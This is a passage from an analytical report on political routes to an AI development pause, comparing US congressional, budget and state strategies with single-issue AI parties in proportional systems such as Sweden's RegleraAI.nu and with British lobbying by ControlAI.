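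Both presidents were fighting wars with public money, but AI companies mostly use private money, so Congress could not stop them by refusing to fund them. It could bar agencies from buying models above a certain training size or leasing federal land for new data centers. It could also write a full pause into a spending bill, but Democrats would have to be ready to shut down the government over it. In the fall of 2025 they held out for 43 days to extend health insurance subsidies, but ended the shutdown without getting the extension.

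A budget bill cannot be filibustered, but Senate rules limit it to provisions whose main effect is on spending or revenue. An outright ban would not qualify, though a tax on computing power used for training might, and a high enough tax would slow the largest projects. Trump would presumably veto such a tax in 2027. It may be the most practical option for a Democratic president with a narrow Senate majority in 2029.

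From January, Democratic chairs can hold hearings without anyone's permission and subpoena safety tests, incident reports and the messages in which executives discussed them. A committee could find out how many incidents like the Hugging Face attack the public has not heard about. Hearings can't stop a training run, but their findings might persuade some of the Republicans whose votes a law would need, provided the chairs don't use the hearings mainly to embarrass Trump.

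States can act without Congress, and California matters most because so many leading AI companies are there. A California pause on training would push some work to Texas or Virginia, where many data centers already are. A ban on selling new systems to Californians would be harder to escape. In 2023 the Supreme Court let California forbid the sale of pork from cruelly confined pigs, even though nearly all of it came from other states. AI companies would still sue, and Trump's Justice Department would probably join them. A governor could also veto the ban, as Gavin Newsom did with a much weaker bill in 2024, but California's voters can pass laws by ballot measure without a governor's signature.

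### When a divide is worth having

A party divide does little harm to a pause where one party can act alone. One party can hold hearings and pass state laws in 2027. Democrats could also pass a federal law alone after 2028 if they won the presidency, kept both chambers and were willing to end the filibuster or use a budget bill. In those cases, one committed party helps a pause more than friendly majorities in both parties. The same is true when the other party's leader already opposes a pause, because a divide would then lose fewer votes.

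A federal law before 2029, by contrast, needs at least six Republican senators if Trump changes his mind and 13 if he does not. Their voters have to accept their support for a pause, and at present those voters mostly do. They may stop if a pause keeps sounding like a Democratic attack on Trump, and more enthusiasm among Democrats would not make up for the lost Republican votes. A treaty also depends on Republican support, because it needs 67 senators whoever is president and has to outlast several elections before China would have much reason to trust it.

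How soon someone expects dangerous AI therefore affects which strategy makes sense. Someone who expects it in ten years can let Democrats claim the issue, build support over a few elections and accept some Republican backlash, but someone who expects it in two needs Republican supporters now. The most valuable convert would then probably be Trump, followed by a senator like Josh Hawley.

Campaigners could try to divide the work, with Democrats running hearings and state campaigns while religious and national security groups approach Republicans separately. But the two efforts would interfere with each other, because Republicans also watch the hearings. A Republican sponsor in either chamber for the first pause bill of 2027 would help, even one with no chance of persuading colleagues, but nobody had volunteered by early December.

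## Small parties in proportional systems

Americans who want a pause have to win over Democrats or Republicans, because a new party would almost certainly get no seats. Campaigners in countries with proportional elections can instead found a niche party, a small party built on one or a few issues that the main parties neglect. Swedish campaigners tried this in 2026.

### What a first seat costs

In a winner-take-all election, each district elects only the candidate with the most votes. A party with 5 percent support spread evenly across the country therefore loses everywhere. In Britain's 2024 election, Reform UK received 14 percent of the vote and five of the 650 seats. Many voters who like a small party expect it to lose and vote for the larger party they dislike less.

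A small party can still win a seat if its supporters live close together. Britain's Greens won their first seat in 2010 with about 1 percent of the national vote by concentrating on Brighton. People who fear superintelligence are not obviously clustered in any one place.

Proportional systems award seats according to each party's share of the vote, but most of them exclude parties below a minimum. Sweden's main rule is 4 percent, according to Sveriges riksdag's *Den nya riksdagen efter valet* (2026). Valmyndigheten's *Valresultat fastställt i 2026 års riksdagsval* (2026) put the number of voters in September's election at 6,834,413. About 6.77 million of their votes were valid, and 4 percent of that is roughly 271,000. The same arithmetic gives these figures for other elections:

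| Election | Share needed | Votes for a first seat |
|---|---|---|
| Dutch lower house, 2025 | One 150th of the vote (0.67%) | About 70,000 |
| Swedish parliament, 2026 | 4% | About 271,000 |
| German parliament, 2025 | 5% | About 2.5 million |
| European Parliament in Germany, 2024 | No legal minimum; about 0.6% in practice | About 230,000 |

A party that just reaches the Dutch threshold gets one seat. In Sweden, a party gets about 14 seats if it just reaches 4 percent of the vote and none if it falls slightly short. In 2025 the Sahra Wagenknecht Alliance, a German populist party, missed the 5 percent threshold by fewer than 10,000 votes and lost all its seats. Parties can win seats in Germany's European elections with a smaller share of the vote, but that may change because EU governments agreed in 2018 to require at least 2 percent in large countries.

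### Dismiss, adopt or oppose

Clearing the threshold also depends on what larger parties do. In the standard theory of elections, a party takes votes from a rival by moving closer to the rival's position. The political scientist Bonnie Meguid argued that large parties can also change an issue's salience, or how much voters care about it, and its ownership, or which party they associate with it. They can do this in three ways:

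| Large party's response | Salience | Ownership | Small party's vote | An AI party's likely experience |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dismiss the issue | Falls | Unchanged | Falls | Voters hear little about a pause and assume it doesn't matter |
| Adopt the small party's position | Rises | Moves to the large party | Falls | A governing party calls for a pause and takes the AI party's voters |
| Oppose it | Rises | Stays more firmly with the small party | Rises | A large party attacks the pause, and everyone who wants one learns whom to vote for |

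*Competition Between Unequals* (Meguid, 2005) tested the theory on the vote shares of green and radical right parties in 17 Western European countries from 1970 to 2000. The large parties' strategies explained these vote shares better than electoral rules, social conditions or the standard theory. Even a large party not competing for the same voters could affect a small party's support.

Meguid's later book, *Party Competition between Unequals*, explains why a party would do that. If a small party takes most of its votes from a large party's rival, the large party may oppose it loudly to build it up. Meguid's example is the French Socialists' treatment of the far-right National Front. The British Greens are the opposite case. After they received about 15 percent of the vote in the 1989 European election, both large parties presented themselves as friends of the environment. In the next European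 election, the Greens got about 3 percent.

Large parties tend to dismiss a small party that looks weak and confront one that is already growing, so some of the apparent effect of their responses may reflect how strong the small party already was. Later research also casts doubt on whether adopting a small party's position helps to beat it. Werner Krause, Denis Cohen and Tarik Abou-Chadi (2023) found no evidence that moving toward the radical right reduces its vote, and *When shifting backfires* examines what large parties gain or lose by copying such parties' hostility to the European Union.

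If a large party sincerely adopted an AI party's policy, the AI party would have succeeded, even if this destroyed it. The greater risk is that a government sets up an AI safety institute, announces that it has dealt with the danger and lets the companies carry on as before. Voters who follow AI only loosely might mistake this for the policy the AI party wanted.

### Animals and pirates

Two families of niche parties have had different results. The Dutch Party for the Animals, founded in 2002, won its first two seats in 2006 and has been in parliament since. Rick Falkvinge, a Swedish software entrepreneur, founded the first Pirate Party in 2006 to loosen copyright law and protect privacy online, and activists in dozens of countries copied it.

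| Party | Early result | Best result | Latest result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Party for the Animals | 0.5%, no seats (2003) | 3.8%, 6 seats (2021) | About 2%, 3 seats (2025) |
| Swedish Pirates | 0.6%, no seats (2006) | 7.1% in the 2009 European election | No seats anywhere above local level since 2014 |
| German Pirates | 2.0%, no seats (2009) | 8.9% in Berlin's 2011 state election | 0.5%, no seats (2024 European election) |
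| Icelandic Pirates | 5.1%, 3 seats (2013) | 14.5%, 10 seats (2016) | 3.0%, no seats (2024) |
| Czech Pirates | 0.8%, no seats (2010) | 10.8%, 22 seats (2017) | 9.0%, 18 seats with Green allies (2025) |

The electoral threshold explains much of this. The Dutch Party for the Animals has never won a large enough share of the vote to meet the Swedish or German threshold. The German Pirates won 2.2 percent in the 2013 national election, which would have been worth three seats in the Netherlands. Sweden's Pirates received 225,915 votes in the 2009 European election, helped by anger at the conviction of the people behind the file-sharing site The Pirate Bay, but only 38,491 in the 2010 national election. Even if all their 2009 voters had returned, they would have had 3.8 percent, still below the threshold.

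But a low threshold is not enough, since the Dutch Pirate Party has never won a seat in the national parliament either. The Party for the Animals also had an issue that the large parties couldn't easily take over. Many of the Christian Democrats' voters were farmers, so any party that hoped to govern with them had to be careful about livestock. The Pirates' original complaint became less urgent once services such as Spotify made music cheap and legal, and Greens and liberals could campaign for online privacy without upsetting their own supporters. The German Pirates also lost goodwill by quarreling in public.

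The Dutch animal party and the Pirates have both had modest policy results. In 2011 the Dutch lower house voted 116 to 30 for a bill by Marianne Thieme, the animal party's leader, to ban slaughter without stunning, but the Senate rejected it the next year. In 2021 the party won an amendment against altering farm animals to fit their housing, but later governments delayed and softened it. The political scientist Simon Otjes found that other Dutch parties paid more attention to animals after the party entered parliament. The Pirates' best moment came in 2012, when the European Parliament rejected ACTA, an international agreement against counterfeiting and piracy, by 478 to 39. The Pirates had only two of the votes, and protests across Europe probably did far more to defeat it.

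An AI party would resemble the Pirates more closely. Interest in AI rises after an incident such as the July attack on Hugging Face and may fall again before the next election. The technology also changes faster than a party can rewrite its program. If voters were alarmed about AI for just one autumn, a Dutch party could still win a seat and four years of speaking time, whereas a Swedish party would need almost four times as many votes to enter parliament.

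### Sweden's single-issue AI party

RegleraAI.nu ("Regulate AI now") called itself a single-issue party and warned that the 2026 parliamentary election could be Sweden's last. Its founder, Axel Wennström, is an AI safety engineer in San Francisco. The other leaders are Olle Häggström, a mathematician at Chalmers University of Technology who signed the 2023 pause letter, and Hugo Eberhard, an algorithm developer.

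The party wanted Sweden to press the United States and China for an agreement to ban superintelligence and pause the race toward more capable systems. It also wanted a national AI safety institute. It did not want to stop people from using existing AI. Its website asked supporters to help distribute ballot papers, which new parties in Sweden largely have to do themselves.

Valmyndigheten's *Fler anmälda partier än någonsin deltar i årets val* (2026) counted 165 parties registered for the parliamentary election that RegleraAI.nu contested. Eight won seats, and the rest together received 1.6 percent of the vote, or roughly 108,000 votes. In *SD tappade runt 80 000 röster och fyra mandat*, the Swedish researcher Hübinette (2026) estimated that small far-right parties took about 80,000 votes from the larger Sweden Democrats. If he is right, all other small parties combined received fewer than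 30,000 votes, so RegleraAI.nu cannot have received more than about 0.4 percent and probably got far less.

The large parties mostly dismissed its issue, as Meguid's theory predicts for such a weak challenger. Häggström raised the question of a pause in the first of three radio debates on AI among the eight parliamentary parties. In the last debate, an interviewer asked Erik Slottner, the minister responsible for digital policy, about researchers who thought AI could threaten human existence within the next parliamentary term. Slottner didn't share that view, and said that if it were true, "the race is already over." He thought it naive to think one minister could influence China's government. Heath (2026) noticed in *Då är loppet redan kört* that the politicians argued readily about familiar subjects but went quieter when the questions were specific to AI. Arpi (2026) observed in *AI-revolutionen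 kräver mer än politikersvar* that Swedish politicians wanted to accelerate while the AI companies were asking for brakes.

Sweden's RegleraAI.nu appears to be the only party founded to restrain AI that sought votes in a national election between 2023 and 2026. No similar party seems to have run in Australia or New Zealand. Some AI-themed parties have had other aims. Sweden's "AI Party," which Flamman's *AI-parti ställer upp i valet* described in July, was an art project led by an avatar of the former prime minister Olof Palme. Denmark's Synthetic Party, covered in Hearing's *A.I. chatbot is leading a Danish political party and setting its policies* (2022), wanted a chatbot's ideas represented in parliament.

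The most electorally successful new party focused on AI supports the technology. Takahiro Anno, a Japanese software engineer and science fiction writer, founded Team Mirai ("Team Future") in May 2025 to modernize government with technology. Two months later it won a seat in Japan's upper house with about 2.6 percent of the proportional vote, and in February 2026 it won 11 seats in the lower house. Japan fills some seats in both houses proportionally, without a national threshold. Team Mirai could also show voters working software, such as tools for following bills and political spending, while a party that wants a pause has nothing comparable to show.

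### Why established parties have not adopted it

No Green, left-wing, Christian or populist party with seats in a national parliament appears to have adopted a pause or a ban on superintelligence by early December 2026. These parties can express concern about AI in ways that fit their existing programs better, without calling for development to stop. Greens can oppose the energy use of data centers, left-wing parties can defend jobs, Christian parties can quote the Pope on human dignity, and populists can attack foreign technology companies.

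If political opportunity theory is right, the demand for a pause should get further where electoral rules let small parties win seats. So far it has gone further in Washington, where several members of Congress support a pause, than in Stockholm or The Hague. This is only weak evidence against the theory, because the leading AI companies are American. A Swedish pause would stop very little AI development, so Slottner could dismiss the question more easily than an American senator could have.

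The Netherlands is the country where a small party can most easily enter parliament, and it also has unusual influence over AI hardware. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips, so the Dutch government could help enforce an international pause by controlling exports. A single member of parliament could not change export policy, but could question ministers about it every week and offer a vote to a government that needed one.

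### One parliamentarian at a time

Britain has a winner-take-all system, and campaigners there have not tried to found a party. ControlAI, a nonprofit that wants to prevent superintelligence, asks for private meetings with individual parliamentarians and then invites them to sign a public statement. Leticia García Martínez, who ran many of the meetings, wrote in May 2025 that she had briefed more than 70 parliamentarians. By December 2025, more than 100 members of Westminster and the devolved legislatures had signed, from several parties. They included Des Browne, a Labour peer and former defense secretary, and Zac Goldsmith, a Conservative peer and former environment minister.

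The signatories warn that superintelligent AI "would compromise national and global security" and call for binding regulation of the most powerful systems. They do not call for a pause, and the regulation could be anything from reporting rules to a ban. Labour had promised binding rules for the most powerful models in its 2024 manifesto, so its members could sign without contradicting their party. A hundred signatures are still more than any AI party has achieved. But signing carries little political risk, particularly for members of the House of Lords, who never face voters and so cannot lose a seat over it.

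ASVA, another British group, is trying to organize voters. Its *Founding Statement* invites people to sign an AI safety pledge and promises to publish the number of signers in each constituency. This suits a winner-take-all system, because an MP who won by 500 votes has reason to care about 600 pledges, provided the MP believes the signers would switch parties over AI.

### Votes taken from a friend

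A small party usually takes votes from whoever is closest to it. In the best-known American example, the 2000 presidential election, the Green candidate Ralph Nader received more than 97,000 votes in Florida, where George W. Bush beat Al Gore by 537. An American AI party would probably do the most damage to the Democrats who had just begun to support a pause.

Opponents can exploit this. *AI Is Now Running a Super PAC* (Griffiths, 2026) describes a new group in New Hampshire that used AI to promote third-party Senate candidates who might draw votes from Republicans. An AI company that wanted to defeat a senator who backed a pause could promote an AI safety candidate in the same way, and the candidate might not know who was helping.

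Supporters of AI safety have argued online about whether to form a party. A commenter on *The case for a pro AI safety political party in the US* objected that almost nobody cares only about AI, and that if enough voters did, members of existing parties would adopt the issue anyway. Another, responding to *The case for an AI safety political party in the US*, feared that AI would become as partisan as the environment. Oliver Kuperman answered that Green candidates in competitive races had influenced Democratic platforms. Both sides may be right, since a small party gains influence by threatening to take votes from a larger one, but carrying out the threat can put an opponent in office.

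In proportional systems, a small party does less damage to its allies if it clears the threshold, because its votes still elect someone who can work with them. Votes for a party below the threshold elect nobody. Hübinette calculated that the Sweden Democrats lost four seats because of votes that went to small far-right parties. The four parties behind the outgoing Swedish government won 173 seats and the four opposition parties won 176, so those votes may have decided which side had a majority. An AI party with 1 percent could have a similar effect on the large party most sympathetic to a pause.

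Organizers of a party also have to spend months raising money and distributing ballot papers across Sweden, when they could be briefing members of parliament, as ControlAI does. A scientist who leads a party may find other parties less willing to listen, although Häggström's party tried to limit this by declaring that it had no ties to any of them.

Sweden's next regular parliamentary election is in 2030. In the meantime, Pause AI Sweden has taken the opposite approach to RegleraAI.nu. In *Bred samlingsregering mot AI-hoten*, Hådén (2026) asked the established parties to cooperate across the left-right divide, and his group called demonstrations for December 5.
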